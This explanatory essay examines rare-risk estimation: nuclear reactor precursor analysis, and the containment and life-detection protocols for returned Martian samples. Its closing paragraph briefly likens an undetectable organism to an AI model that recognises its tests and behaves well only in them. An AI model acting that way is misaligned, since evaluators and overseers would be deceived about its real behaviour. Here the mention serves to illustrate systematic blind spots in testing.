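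Wheatley and colleagues accept that regulators need a separate analysis for each plant, but they defend pooling data across plants to estimate overall risk. Most existing reactors belong to the same generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers, such as leaks and power failures. Accidents have also been preceded by similar events at other plants, which suggests that the plants are alike enough to pool.

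The argument that plants have improved is harder to judge from accidents alone. Owners fix something after every accident, so they can always say that the record describes plants that no longer exist. Three major accidents are too few to show whether the fixes worked, but near misses are common enough to show a trend.

### Using near misses as data

A precursor is an event that completes part of an accident sequence without reaching core damage. Precursor analysis estimates how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail as well.

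Suppose the plant in the earlier worked example, which has two emergency generators, loses outside power and one generator fails. The core would be damaged only if the second generator also failed and the staff could not restore power in time. If the generators fail independently, the probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. With the 5% share of common-cause failures, the first failure raises the probability of the second from 0.02 to 0.068, and the probability of core damage becomes 0.0068. The NRC's value for a real event of this kind, at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania in 1978, is 0.006.

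This figure is the conditional core damage probability. If pᵢ is its value for the i-th precursor, the estimated frequency of core damage is

core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years of operation.

A thousand events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage therefore count as one core melt. An ordinary PRA has to estimate how often every sequence begins, whereas this method takes the beginnings from the record of actual events, including combinations that nobody had thought of. Analysts then need to model only the steps that did not happen.

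The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has applied this method to American reactors since 1979. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes it as the pioneer of the field. If something disturbed the plant, such as a power failure, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance. If equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the result is at least one in 1,000.

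A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975 ranks highest on the NRC's list of significant precursors, just above Rancho Seco. The NRC puts the probability that it would have led to core damage at 0.4. An engineer was using a candle to look for air leaks around some cables and set them alight. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and the staff kept it cool with pumps meant for other purposes.

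Few recent events come close to that. The latest significant precursor on the 2024 list dates from 2002, when inspectors found severe damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. An inspection identified a tenth. The programme identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

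### What the near misses add up to

Wheatley and colleagues combined American precursors with events from other countries to estimate the core damage frequency in four regions. One co-author, Olivier Nusbaumer, works at the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland. They had probabilities from precursor analyses for the United States, but for the other regions they had to convert each event's level on the International Nuclear Event Scale into a probability, a step they describe as very imprecise. They modelled the number of precursors as a Poisson variable and the probabilities as independent random draws, which gave a range for each estimate.

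The results below are core melts per 10,000 reactor-years. The range in brackets runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Region | Reactor-years | From the named accident | From other precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, whole history | 4,300 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) | 2.5 (1.4 to 3.6) |
| US, since 1980 | 3,440 | none | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) |
| North-western Europe and Canada | 5,500 | none | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.5) |
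| Japan, Korea and India | 2,800 | 12.1 (Fukushima Daiichi and Daini) | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.1) |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) | 4.8 (3.0 to 6.1) |

The two American rows imply a rate of about 22 per 10,000 reactor-years before 1980, close to the 23 the NRC estimated for 1969 to 1979 and about 40 times the Reactor Safety Study's forecast. The critics therefore seem to be right about the reactors of the 1970s, although three events make up about nine-tenths of the total. Three Mile Island counts as one full core melt, and Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco are counted at the NRC's values.

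Since 1980 the American rate has been about 0.6 per 10,000, close to the median of 0.5 in the plants' own risk studies. Wheatley and colleagues describe a hundredfold fall after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to new equipment and the lessons of the accident. The averages in the table show a smaller fall, by a factor of about 35, or 17 if Three Mile Island itself is excluded. Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports current estimates below 1 per 10,000 for American plants, and perhaps as low as 0.1 for plants with good safety systems and little exposure to outside hazards.

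The agreement with PRA is weaker evidence than it seems, because precursor analysis is not independent of PRA. *Lessons learned on probabilistic methodology for precursor analyses* (Babst et al., 2016) explains that analysts calculate the conditional probabilities with existing PRA models. If a model underestimates how often the last safeguard fails, both the forecast and the risk estimated from near misses will be too low. The NRC's models also left out some hazards for years. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all of them only in 2017 and added high winds in 2020, and most of the models still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant.

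Full accidents cause a different problem. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a core-damage probability of 1 because the core melted. But the valve might have closed, so an event that began the same way would not always end in a meltdown. Wheatley and colleagues point out that using 1 in the sum makes the total too high. They also note that the accident could have been worse, which a count of damaged cores does not reflect.

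Near misses can give little warning of a rare outside event, such as the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Without the 2011 events, the estimated accident rate for Japan, Korea and India is 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years, about the same as for north-western Europe. Including them raises the estimate almost tenfold. At the lower rate, one accident in the region's history would not have been very surprising, but the ordinary near misses did not show that a single tsunami could destroy three reactors.

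Wheatley and colleagues proposed simpler, generic models so that analysts could treat events from many countries in the same way. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022) took up the proposal in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*. Such models would make countries easier to compare, but they would still depend on someone having thought of the right hazards.

### Better at ranking than at totals

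PRA has been most reliable at identifying which weaknesses matter. It had identified small leaks as a danger before Three Mile Island and long power failures before Fukushima. The recent American record also fits its ranking of weaknesses. Losses of outside power are among the disturbances that most often produce precursors, and emergency generators are among the equipment that most often fails in those precursors. The 16 generator precursors from 2022 to 2024 match the programme's highest three-year total, so regulators can see where to look even though the total number of precursors is low.

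Wheatley and colleagues likewise think that PRA is mainly useful for comparing options, such as two designs or two repairs. They are more doubtful about absolute totals, partly because no one can prove that the list of sequences is complete. The model for Leibstadt has more than 200 initiating events and over 21,000 basic events, including human errors and equipment out for maintenance. Even so, Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30% of the non-negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

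Leaving an accident sequence out of a model always makes the total too low. The omission often cancels out in a comparison, but a ranking can include only the causes that analysts modeled. If a study of Fukushima Daiichi left out tsunamis, it would give the owner no reason to move the generators to higher ground, however well it ranked the other causes.

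## How Martian samples would be contained

Reactor engineers know what they have to contain and have records of how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody knows whether Mars has life, so nobody can list the ways a Martian organism might cause harm. Space agencies therefore concentrate on the chance that unsterilised material escapes, which they can analyse.

Besides back contamination, planetary protection covers forward contamination, in which a spacecraft carries Earth organisms to another world and could spoil the search for life there. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to avoid both and to take "appropriate measures" where necessary, but it does not specify the measures. NASA (2024) notes in its planetary protection handbook that the treaty doesn't define harmful contamination either, so the meaning could change as scientists learned more. The Committee on Space Research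 (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes guidelines, and each space agency sets its own detailed rules.

### From guessed probabilities to counted spores

Agencies first tried to calculate the risk of forward contamination. In the 1960s the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman proposed a simple formula. For one part of a spacecraft that reaches its target, it is

probability of contamination ≈ N × P(release) × P(survival) × P(growth)

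N is the number of microbes on the part at launch. The other factors are the probabilities that a single microbe gets out of the spacecraft, that it is still alive by then, and that it multiplies. An analyst weights each part's result by the chance that the part reaches the planet, then adds up the weighted results.

DiNicola (2026), in *Modeling the Forward Probability of Contamination (PC)*, went back to the figures that NASA used for Viking, the two landers that looked for life on Mars in 1976. Each lander had about 14 million spores, which are bacteria in a dormant and very hardy form, trapped inside its materials. The project gave each spore a 1 in 10,000 chance of release, a 1 in 1,600 chance of survival and a one in a million chance of growth:

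1.4 × 10⁷ × 10⁻⁴ × 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷

With all the other parts included, the total probability for each spacecraft was about 5 × 10⁻⁵, half of NASA's limit. Most of the safety came from baking the landers before launch. DiNicola calculates that without baking, the probability would have been about 0.25, nearly all of it from spores on the lander's surfaces and insulation.

The growth factor was the weakest because no one had measured how often a spore would grow on Mars. The figure of one in a million was a judgement, and the lander's result was proportional to it. If the true value had been one in 10,000, the lander alone would have exceeded the limit for the entire spacecraft. DiNicola also reports concerns that some of the probabilities are hard to trace to a source, and that multiplying them implicitly treats them as independent.

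For Mars, agencies later replaced most of this calculation with fixed requirements. COSPAR sorts missions by target and type into five categories, from Category I (no requirements) to Category V (missions that return to Earth). A Mars lander is in Category IV, and NASA allows fewer than 500,000 spores in total on the hardware that lands. Technicians check this by swabbing surfaces, heating the samples to kill everything except spores, and counting the colonies that grow. NASA based the limit on how clean the Viking landers were before baking, when each had between 200,000 and 260,000 spores on its surfaces. A spore count is far easier to verify than a probability of growth, but a limit based on what engineers achieved in 1975 doesn't show how likely contamination is.

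Fixed limits also require agencies to know the system well. Astronauts would shed microbes all the time, so no crewed mission to Mars could meet a limit on spores at launch. NASA now lets missions propose other ways to reach the same goal, and calculation is coming back in a better form. For Europa Clipper, which NASA launched in 2024 to fly past Jupiter's moon Europa, analysts used a term that behaves like 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. This is the probability that at least one of N microbes survives if each has probability s of surviving. If s is 0.001 and N is a million, multiplying them gives 1,000, which cannot be a probability. The new term gives practically 1, even after technicians remove nine-tenths of the microbes. DiNicola reports that large-scale cleaning would not have significantly reduced Europa Clipper's contamination risk.

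Neither approach works for samples from Mars. Technicians can't count organisms that may not exist, and analysts have no basis for estimating how well such organisms would grow on Earth.

### The Apollo quarantine

NASA has quarantined samples before, when the first crews returned from the Moon. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from Mars?* (2023), managers ignored early warnings from some of NASA's own experts, and Apollo 11 might have flown without any protection against lunar microbes if academic scientists, the Public Health Service, the US Army and others had not pressed for precautions. NASA then began building the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston before its design was finished. The laboratory had sealed glove boxes for the rocks and living quarters for the returning crews.

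The Apollo 11 quarantine plan called for barriers to separate the crew and the rocks from the rest of the world for about three weeks. Within minutes of the landing in the Pacific in July 1969, a recovery swimmer opened the capsule's hatch to pass in isolation suits, so air and lunar dust could escape from the cabin. The astronauts put on the suits, climbed into a raft and went by helicopter to a ship, where they entered a sealed trailer. NASA had considered hoisting the closed capsule aboard with the crew inside, but judged this too dangerous for them. At the laboratory in Houston, gloves leaked, and exposed workers had to join the quarantine.

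NASA planned to open the hatch because it gave more weight to a known danger to three astronauts than to a hypothetical danger to everyone else. An analyst who multiplied the failure probabilities of the suits, the trailer and the laboratory would have missed this risk, because it did not come from an equipment failure. The lack of harm doesn't show that the quarantine worked, since the rocks contained no life and a leak would have had no biological effect. NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14.

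A robotic mission has no crew to rescue, which removes the strongest reason for opening a container early. COSPAR also requires a mission to "break the chain of contact" with Mars. Hardware that has touched Mars, or touched something that has, may return to Earth only if it is sealed inside a clean container or sterilised.

### One in a million

In 1999 NASA's planetary protection officer, John Rummel, drafted a requirement that a Mars mission have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle 0.2 micrometres (0.0002 millimetres) or more across. He based the limit on particle size because engineers can design a barrier against a given size, whereas a gas-tight seal would be harder to build and to monitor throughout the flight.

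The European Space Agency (ESA) later asked for a review of this limit. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), by a group of 12 experts, separates the chance of a release from the chance that a release would do harm:

P(harm) = P(release) × P(harm, given release)

Released material would cause harm only if it contained something alive. That organism would have to survive on a planet much warmer, wetter and richer in oxygen than its own, multiply and spread, and then cause disease or displace Earth's species. The group thought significant harm unlikely but could not estimate how often it would occur. The second factor, the probability that a release causes harm, cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound on the probability of release is also an upper bound on the probability of harm. Like the simple version of the cosmic-ray argument, this reasoning doesn't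 require a theory of how the harm would occur.

It still leaves open why the bound should be one in a million. The group justified the number by comparing it with limits that regulators already used:

| What the standard limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| A living microbe remaining on a sterilised surgical item | 10⁻⁶ per item |
| Cancer from food from animals exposed to carcinogens (US) | 10⁻⁶ per person per lifetime |
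| Death of an individual, as a general guide (UK) | 10⁻⁶ per person per year |
| Large release of radioactivity from a future reactor (international) | 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year |
| Nuclear accident that kills 100 or more people (UK) | 10⁻⁵ per year, with 10⁻⁷ as the goal |

Although the numbers look similar, a risk of one in a million per year is, over a 70-year life, about 70 times as large as a lifetime risk of one in a million. The European Science Foundation traces the one-in-a-million figure to a 1973 US notice that treated such a risk as essentially zero, and admits that a justification is almost impossible to find. The US guideline on sterilisation calls the choice "strictly arbitrary".

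The sterilisation standard is the closest precedent, because it limits the chance that a microbe remains, whether or not the microbe is dangerous. But a contaminated scalpel threatens one patient, whereas in the most extreme case a release from a Martian sample would kill everyone on Earth, and a one in a million chance of that amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. No one in the debate thinks a release would be that bad, but the limit covers only the chance of release, so accepting it also means accepting the experts' judgement that harm is unlikely. Rummel had meant the number as a starting point that the public and governments already accepted and that was strict enough to expose problems of design and cost.

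The group added a second requirement, that the mission use the best available technology to reduce the chance and size of a release. It based this on the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. A stricter version of the principle would forbid the mission unless its planners could show that it posed no appreciable risk. The group set that version aside because nobody could show this, so the mission would have to be cancelled. That reason will not persuade anyone who thinks the mission should be cancelled.

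### A smaller particle

The original size of 0.2 micrometres matched the pore size of the filters that laboratories use to sterilise liquids. It was also consistent with the conclusion of a 1999 workshop that the smallest free-living cell would be about 0.25 micrometres across, give or take 0.05. Participants based this estimate on the molecules a cell needs. A cell 0.05 micrometres across, for example, would have room for only about eight genes.

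Microbiologists then found smaller organisms. Some bacteria from a Greenland ice core grew after passing through a 0.1-micrometre filter, and a common ocean bacterium, *Pelagibacter ubique*, can be as narrow as 0.12 micrometres. The European Science Foundation's group also decided to include particles that cannot reproduce on their own. The smallest known virus measures 0.017 micrometres. Gene transfer agents, virus-like particles that carry genes between bacteria, start at about 0.03 micrometres and can pass genes even to unrelated species.

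The group therefore lowered the size to 0.01 micrometres, a twentieth of the original, and kept the probability at one in a million. If engineers cannot meet that at reasonable cost, independent experts may approve a size of up to 0.05 micrometres, but never more. The group considered the risk from Martian viruses almost negligible, because a virus needs a host it is adapted to, but could not show that it was zero.

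The limit on particle size therefore depends more on biology than it appears to from the formula. The limit is based on the assumption that Martian life would be no smaller than the smallest life found on Earth so far. That assumption failed once in 13 years, so the group recommended regular reviews.

### Why one number was not enough

Engineers then had to show that a real spacecraft could meet the limit. The joint NASA and ESA programme planned to land its capsule in the Utah desert without a parachute. A parachute can't fail if there isn't one, but the container inside the capsule has to withstand the impact. By the rule of three, it would take three million drops without a failure to show directly that the container fails less than once in a million landings.

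Sanderson, Braverman and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification and Reliability Assessment for Mars Sample Return*, used simulations instead. They counted containment as no longer assured if the container's peak acceleration exceeded 3,000 times Earth's gravity. That acceleration depends on 15 properties of the carbon fibre and Kevlar in the capsule, such as stiffness and strength, and engineers had measured each property between 3 and 12 times. Sanderson and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each set of measurements, drew 25 combinations of values and simulated a landing with each. They then built a statistical model that predicts the acceleration for combinations they had not simulated and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

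The researchers concluded that the one-in-a-million goal is feasible. But a dozen measurements are too few to show how weak the weakest fibre in a million would be, so that part of the answer comes from the assumed shape of the distributions, which they chose partly from engineering custom. The study also covers only one way for the container to fail and only variation in the materials. It leaves out, for instance, the possibility that a micrometeoroid pierces the container on the way home, which the European Science Foundation had raised.

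By December 2025 the programme had given up relying on a single probability. Clement (2025), in *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance*, explained that it could not apply such a standard with high certainty to every phase of the mission. Clement is the programme's planetary protection engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. NASA's own rules accept a release probability below one in a million for each phase but do not require it. (Even if every phase met that figure, the total for the mission could be several times higher.) The programme proposed a different standard of performance for each kind of problem:

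- Where only analysis is possible, as with stray dust, engineers would show that a release is very unlikely and leave a large margin for error, for example by aiming for a probability of 10⁻⁸.
- Where they can build a physical barrier, they would show by ordinary engineering methods that it holds in selected extreme cases, such as landings with a probability of about one in a million.
- Where mass, the environment or another basic limit rules out both of these, they would use the best available technology.

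The second standard makes the landing problem easier to test, because engineers can choose a very bad landing and show that the container survives it, rather than prove how often it would break across all possible landings. They still have to choose the right bad landings, much as the designers of early reactors had to choose which accidents were credible. The third standard sets no bound and applies to systems that cannot meet a numerical target, so the programme would have the weakest assurance where containment is hardest.

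### The assurance case

Results of such different kinds cannot be multiplied into one probability, so the programme planned to combine them in an assurance case. This is a structured document that supports a top claim with evidence, such as test results, calculations and measurements, and with arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and a reviewer can start at the top and follow any branch down to the data. AI developers use the same form for their safety cases.

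In Clement's version, the top claim is that the return is sufficiently safe for the Earth's biosphere. Two claims support it: that the mission breaks the chain of contact at Mars, and that the container holds through landing. To support the first, engineers might argue that the lander keeps the outside of the sample container clean while loading it, citing tests before launch and data sent back from Mars. Clement expects reviewers without technical training to find this format easy to follow. The format also allows non-numerical evidence. But it has no rule for how much evidence is enough, so whether the return is "sufficiently" safe remains a matter of judgement.

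COSPAR's rules, as the European Science Foundation summarised them, call for a sample-return mission to be approved before launch, again before the spacecraft leaves Mars, and again before it commits to entering the Earth's atmosphere. Clement argued that the last of these comes too late for a formal review. The spacecraft would be travelling at about 12 kilometres per second, and controllers would have four days between aiming it at the Earth and releasing the capsule, or about two days on a compressed schedule. They would have only two chances to release the capsule, a day and a half apart. If they declined both, the samples would stay in orbit around the Sun.

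The programme therefore wanted to complete its reviews while the spacecraft was still orbiting Mars, where it could wait for a later opportunity. After that, permission to continue would depend on conditions agreed in advance, such as the accuracy of the trajectory. This spares controllers from deciding in a hurry whether to throw away a mission worth billions of dollars, but it works only for problems the reviewers have foreseen.

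### The critics and NASA's reply

Some critics doubt that NASA is the right body to make these judgements. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its planetary protection group works mostly on cleaning outgoing spacecraft and claims no special expertise in biosafety. It was unclear how much specialists in dangerous pathogens would be involved. The samples would go to a laboratory with the highest level of biological containment, but a 2022 study from King's College London counted 71 accidental or deliberate releases of pathogens between 1975 and 2016. NASA's Genesis capsule, which carried particles from the Sun, also crashed in Utah in 2004 because a sensor that should have triggered its parachute was the wrong way round. The design review, the verification tests and a special final review all missed the mistake.

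Others object to the environmental review that American law requires. Chester Everline, a systems engineer at JPL, wrote in a public comment that the review gave the impression that nothing harmful was likely to come back from Mars, but based this on expert consensus rather than observation. He argued that NASA could neither rule out harm nor completely protect against it, because almost nothing is known about how Martian material would interact with life on Earth. Barry DiGregorio, who founded a group opposed to the mission, wants scientists to examine the samples on a space station or a Moon base.

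Nick Benardini, NASA's planetary protection officer, replied that the agency now works closely with outside experts, unlike in the Apollo years, and that its risk assessments already allow for unlikely events with severe consequences. He saw no major technical obstacle to building the laboratory. Scientists who support the return add that a station could not carry the instruments they need. A good electron microscope for finding viruses, for example, is about six metres tall.

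Benardini's answer addresses oversight better than it addresses Everline's objection, because more outside reviewers could catch a mistake like the one on Genesis but would have no more data on Martian organisms than NASA does. The best reason to think the danger is small is that disease-causing microbes are usually closely adapted to their hosts, and Martian microbes would have had no hosts on Earth to adapt to. But the geneticist Joshua Lederberg pointed out in 1999 that human immune systems would be equally unprepared for Martian microbes, and called the result "a conceptual impasse".

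China may face the decision before NASA does. An independent board found in 2023 that the joint programme had no credible schedule or budget, and the spending agreement that Congress passed in January 2026 did not support it in its existing form. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in about 2028 and to bring back at least 500 grams of Martian material in about 2031. China is bound by Article IX but not by NASA's standards, so it will have to decide for itself which measures are appropriate.

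## Testing returned samples for an unknown organism

A sample has to stay contained only until someone decides it is safe to release. A space agency could sterilise Martian rock before sending pieces to scientists in many countries, but heat or radiation strong enough to kill any organism would also damage some of the chemistry they want to study. To release untreated rock, the agency would need a test for an organism that nobody has seen. NASA built one such test in the 1970s, and scientists still argue about the results.

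### Viking's tests for life

Each of the two Viking landers carried three experiments that kept Martian soil in a chamber and monitored it for signs of metabolism. A fourth instrument heated soil and identified any organic (carbon-based) molecules that came off.

Most of the argument concerns the Labeled Release experiment. *Clays and the Origin of Life* describes how the lander wetted the soil with a weak solution of seven simple nutrients containing radioactive carbon. Microbes that fed on the nutrients would give off radioactive gas, which a detector could measure. As a control, the lander repeated the test on other soil that it had heated enough to kill microbes. On both landers, fresh soil gave off gas almost immediately and heated soil gave off almost none. The experiment's designer, Gilbert Levin, points out in *Analysis of evidence of Mars life* (2007) that these results met the project's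 pre-mission criteria for detecting life.

Results from the other instruments gave reasons to doubt that the soil contained life. In the Gas Exchange experiment, wet soil released a burst of oxygen, but the reaction was very fast and also occurred in heated soil, so it was probably ordinary chemistry. The fourth instrument found no organic molecules at a level of one part per billion. *What Is Life—and How Do We Search for It in Other Worlds?* calls this the main argument against life, because life without organic matter is hard to imagine. Many scientists concluded that strong oxidants in the soil had broken down the nutrients. According to *Venus-Earth-Mars*, the mission's biologists thought that these oxidants, extreme dryness and ultraviolet light made the surface of Mars self-sterilising.

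The main argument later weakened. In 2008 the Phoenix lander discovered perchlorates, salts that destroy organic molecules when heated, and Viking's instrument heated the soil. *Martian Methyl Chloride. A lesson in uncertainty* (2013) recounts that Viking detected methyl chloride, a simple organic molecule, but that scientists attributed it to reactions inside the lander. *Homochirality* (2020) notes that the Curiosity rover has found organic molecules on Mars since 2012.

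An oxidant could still have produced the gas, so none of this shows that Viking found life, and most scientists reject Levin's claim. The third incubation experiment is also unresolved. The soil took up radioactive carbon from the gas above it, as microbes might, but *A Technical Reanalysis of the Viking Carbon Assimilation-Pyrolytic Release Experiment* (2026) notes that alkaline soil can also hold such carbon as carbonate.

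Levin also objected that scientists had judged his experiment by a criterion they added after seeing the results. When the lander gave a second dose of nutrients to soil that had reacted to the first, no new gas appeared, and scientists counted this against life. Levin was right that the criterion was new, but the original criteria did not allow for lifeless soil that reacts like a living thing and stops reacting when heated. Heating can distinguish life from a chemical that survives heat, but not from one that heat breaks down. Scientists did not know how lifeless Martian soil behaves, so they could not interpret the result.

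### From harm to presence

A laboratory that tests returned samples will have better instruments than the Viking landers had and can repeat its own measurements, but it still has to decide what to look for. A draft protocol that NASA published in 2002 allowed untreated material to be released only if it contained no self-replicating life or life-related molecules and did not harm Earth organisms exposed to it.

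The second condition is hard to test. *Sample Containment and Biohazard Evaluation*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2009 report on Mars samples, points out that laboratories with the highest levels of containment do not routinely test unknown materials. They study material already suspected of causing disease, rather than screening ordinary soil and rock for possible hazards. A laboratory could also expose only a few species to Martian rock, so finding no harm would still leave nearly all species untested.

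Official advice also conflicted on when these tests were needed. A 2002 National Research Council report would have allowed small untreated pieces of a sample to leave containment if they contained no detectable carbon compounds and no sign of past or present life. NASA's draft required the full set of hazard tests regardless of the chemical results.

In *COSPAR Sample Safety Assessment Framework (SSAF)*, Kminek, Benardini and colleagues (2022) concluded that nobody can reliably predict what an organism will do in a new environment, even when it comes from Earth. Their framework therefore covers only whether scientists can exclude the presence of Martian life in the samples. Scientists start by assuming that the samples do contain life and test whether they can reject that assumption, because the worst mistake in a safety assessment is to miss life that is there. Scientists searching for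 life usually start from the opposite assumption, because their worst mistake would be to announce a false discovery.

Kminek and colleagues left three issues open:

- how sure scientists must be that Martian life is absent;
- how well the tests work on analogue samples, meaning material from Earth that resembles Martian rock;
- what contamination the spacecraft and the laboratories will add.

### The three-step protocol

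A joint NASA and ESA team worked on a detailed protocol until August 2024. *Mars sample return campaign* (McDonnell, Teece and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, which the agencies are still considering. The paper defines a biological hazard as a biologically active Martian agent, of organic origin, that could substantially harm any part of the Earth's biosphere if it escaped. The definition covers disease-causing microbes, substances that multiply, and invasive species that displace native ones, but not fossils, which are very unlikely to be active.

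The team found no practical test or series of tests that would rule out Martian microbes, because life on Earth alone is too varied. The protocol therefore uses three steps to look for the chemical traces that living things leave.

Testers need to measure how a sample varies before they choose which parts to test. Each of the Perseverance rover's rock cores weighs about 10 to 25 grams, and a laboratory can use up only part of it. Microbes in rock tend to live in tiny cracks and pores or on particular minerals, so one piece could be clean while another a millimetre away is not. The National Academies recommended first mapping the minerals with methods that do not damage the rock, such as X-ray scans, and then taking pieces from the places most likely to hold life.

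One test compares the sample's organic chemistry with what lifeless processes produce. Lifeless reactions tend to make a broad mixture of molecules, while life makes large amounts of a few and builds everything else from them. For example, organisms on Earth make most of their proteins from 20 amino acids and almost always use only one of the two mirror-image forms, whereas lifeless reactions usually make both forms in equal amounts. The team calls the lifeless pattern the abiotic baseline. A Martian organism might use different building blocks, but if it is carbon-based, it should still make some molecules far more often than expected by chance.

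This addresses the weakness in Viking's tests, because scientists no longer have to guess what Martian microbes eat. But they do have to know the baseline, and their knowledge of it is incomplete. *The abiotic background as a central component* (Teece, Beaty and colleagues, 2025) lists the Martian baseline and the instruments' detection limits among the subjects that need more research. If an unknown process on Mars makes lopsided mixtures without life, scientists will raise a false alarm. Setting the baseline so wide that traces of real organisms fall inside it would be a more dangerous error.

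If the chemistry shows signs of life, the next step is to determine whether they are ancient, recent or from Earth. Organic matter decays in recognisable ways. Fats lose their reactive parts and turn into plain hydrocarbons, and long chains break into fragments. Mars's oxidising soil and strong radiation break down proteins and genetic material quickly in geological terms, so finding them intact would suggest recent life. If everything looks old and degraded, scientists could declare the sample safe to a stated level of confidence. That judgement would rely largely on patterns of decay seen on Earth, and McDonnell and colleagues warn that these may not all apply on Mars.

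Next, scientists check whether a recent signal came from Earth. Martian rock probably contains less than 10 to 40 parts per million of organic carbon, so a trace of lubricant or a few microbes from a clean room could overwhelm it. NASA has catalogued microbes from the rooms where engineers assembled the rover, and clean surfaces called witness plates collect whatever settles during assembly and handling. Scientists can compare both with what they find in the rock.

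If the origin is still unclear, the laboratory reads the sequence of any genetic material or protein directly. The team rejected the usual method, which first makes millions of copies of the DNA, because it can also copy contaminants and works only on molecules like those of Earth life. One method that skips this copying needs about 2 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, roughly the amount in a few hundred bacteria, so a smaller population could escape detection.

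A sequence that matches nothing in the databases may have to count as hazardous until someone shows otherwise. However, McDonnell and colleagues accept that life on Earth and Mars might share an origin or use very similar molecules, so a Martian microbe could look like an unfamiliar contaminant. They want to rule out contamination as thoroughly as possible before anyone claims to have found life. That is sensible for science, but for safety it is worse to dismiss a real Martian organism as contamination than to mistake a contaminant for Martian life.

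### Hold and review

If scientists find signs of recent life that they cannot confidently trace to Earth, the Martian samples go into "hold and review". The material stays in containment unless the laboratory sterilises it, even if nobody has shown that the organism is dangerous. Experts decide what further tests to run.

The review is supposed to determine whether the source of the signal can reproduce and cause harm. But McDonnell and colleagues found no definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry is alive and able to reproduce. Microbiologists can grow only some of the microbes that live in ordinary soil, and they would know even less about what a Martian one needs. If nothing grew in the laboratory, the organism might be dead or lack the right conditions. A hold could therefore last for years, and sterilisation might be the only way to end it.

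In *Mars Sample Return*, Smith and McDonnell (2025) nevertheless say that an effective and comprehensive assessment is feasible without using too much rock or relying on traditional microbiology. This is plausible if the assessment only has to determine whether the samples contain traces of recent life. The protocol keeps every suspicious sample contained, which avoids the harder question of what a Martian organism would do on Earth.

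### How many clean results are enough

The rule of three would require about three million clean pieces of rock to support a one-in-a-million claim, but the agencies will have a few hundred grams at most. The team therefore uses Bayesian statistics, which start with a probability based on what scientists already know (the prior) and revise it after each result.

Suppose that the prior probability of life in a core is p, and that each piece tested has a probability d of revealing the life if it is there. If lifeless rock always tests clean and the results are independent, the probability of life after n clean results is

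p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

Take a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a 50% chance of detection per piece. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the team.) Ten clean results in a row would happen only once in 1,024 times if life were present:

0.001 × 0.5¹⁰ / (0.001 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.999) ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁷

That is just below one in a million. The tests account for a factor of about 1,000, and the prior accounts for the other 1,000. To get below one in a million, the laboratory would need 14 clean pieces with a prior of 1 in 100, or four with a prior of 1 in 100,000.

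The number of clean results needed also depends on where the pieces come from. If life occupies only a twentieth of the rock and the laboratory picks pieces at random, the chance of detecting it in each piece falls from 50% to 2.5%, and the laboratory needs 273 clean results to reach the same probability. At a tenth of a gram each, those pieces would weigh more than the largest core, which makes the first step of the protocol very important.

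Cressie (2025), a statistician on the team, explained in a seminar how the team would choose the number of pieces to take from each tube. The best number depends on how much risk the agencies will tolerate, such as one in a million, and on three other quantities from the Bayesian design. Because the samples are still on Mars, Cressie finds the number by running many random simulations of the sampling.

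### A blind spot that every test shares

The calculation assumes that each new piece gives the laboratory another chance to find the organism. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the organism is of a kind that none of the tests can detect, for example because its chemistry falls within the lifeless baseline. Every piece would then test clean for the same reason. If b is the probability of such a blind spot, the chance of n clean results when life is present is no longer (1 − d)ⁿ but

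b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ

More testing shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves b unchanged. The table shows this with the same prior and the same 50% chance of detection for organisms the tests can detect.

| Clean results | Chance of life per million, no blind spot | Chance of life per million, 1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 31 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 10 |

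With the blind spot, the probability that the rock holds life never falls below about 1 in 100,000, ten times the tolerated risk, however many pieces the laboratory tests. This minimum is roughly the prior probability of life multiplied by the probability of the blind spot. After ten clean results, if the rock does hold life, there is a 91% chance that the tests cannot detect it, so testing an eleventh piece would reveal very little.

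The same problem arises with common-cause failure in a reactor, where a third generator adds little if one fault can stop all three, and with an AI model that recognises its tests and behaves well in all of them. *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) makes the underlying point that statistical methods cannot detect a systematic error, so the experiment has to be designed to guard against it.

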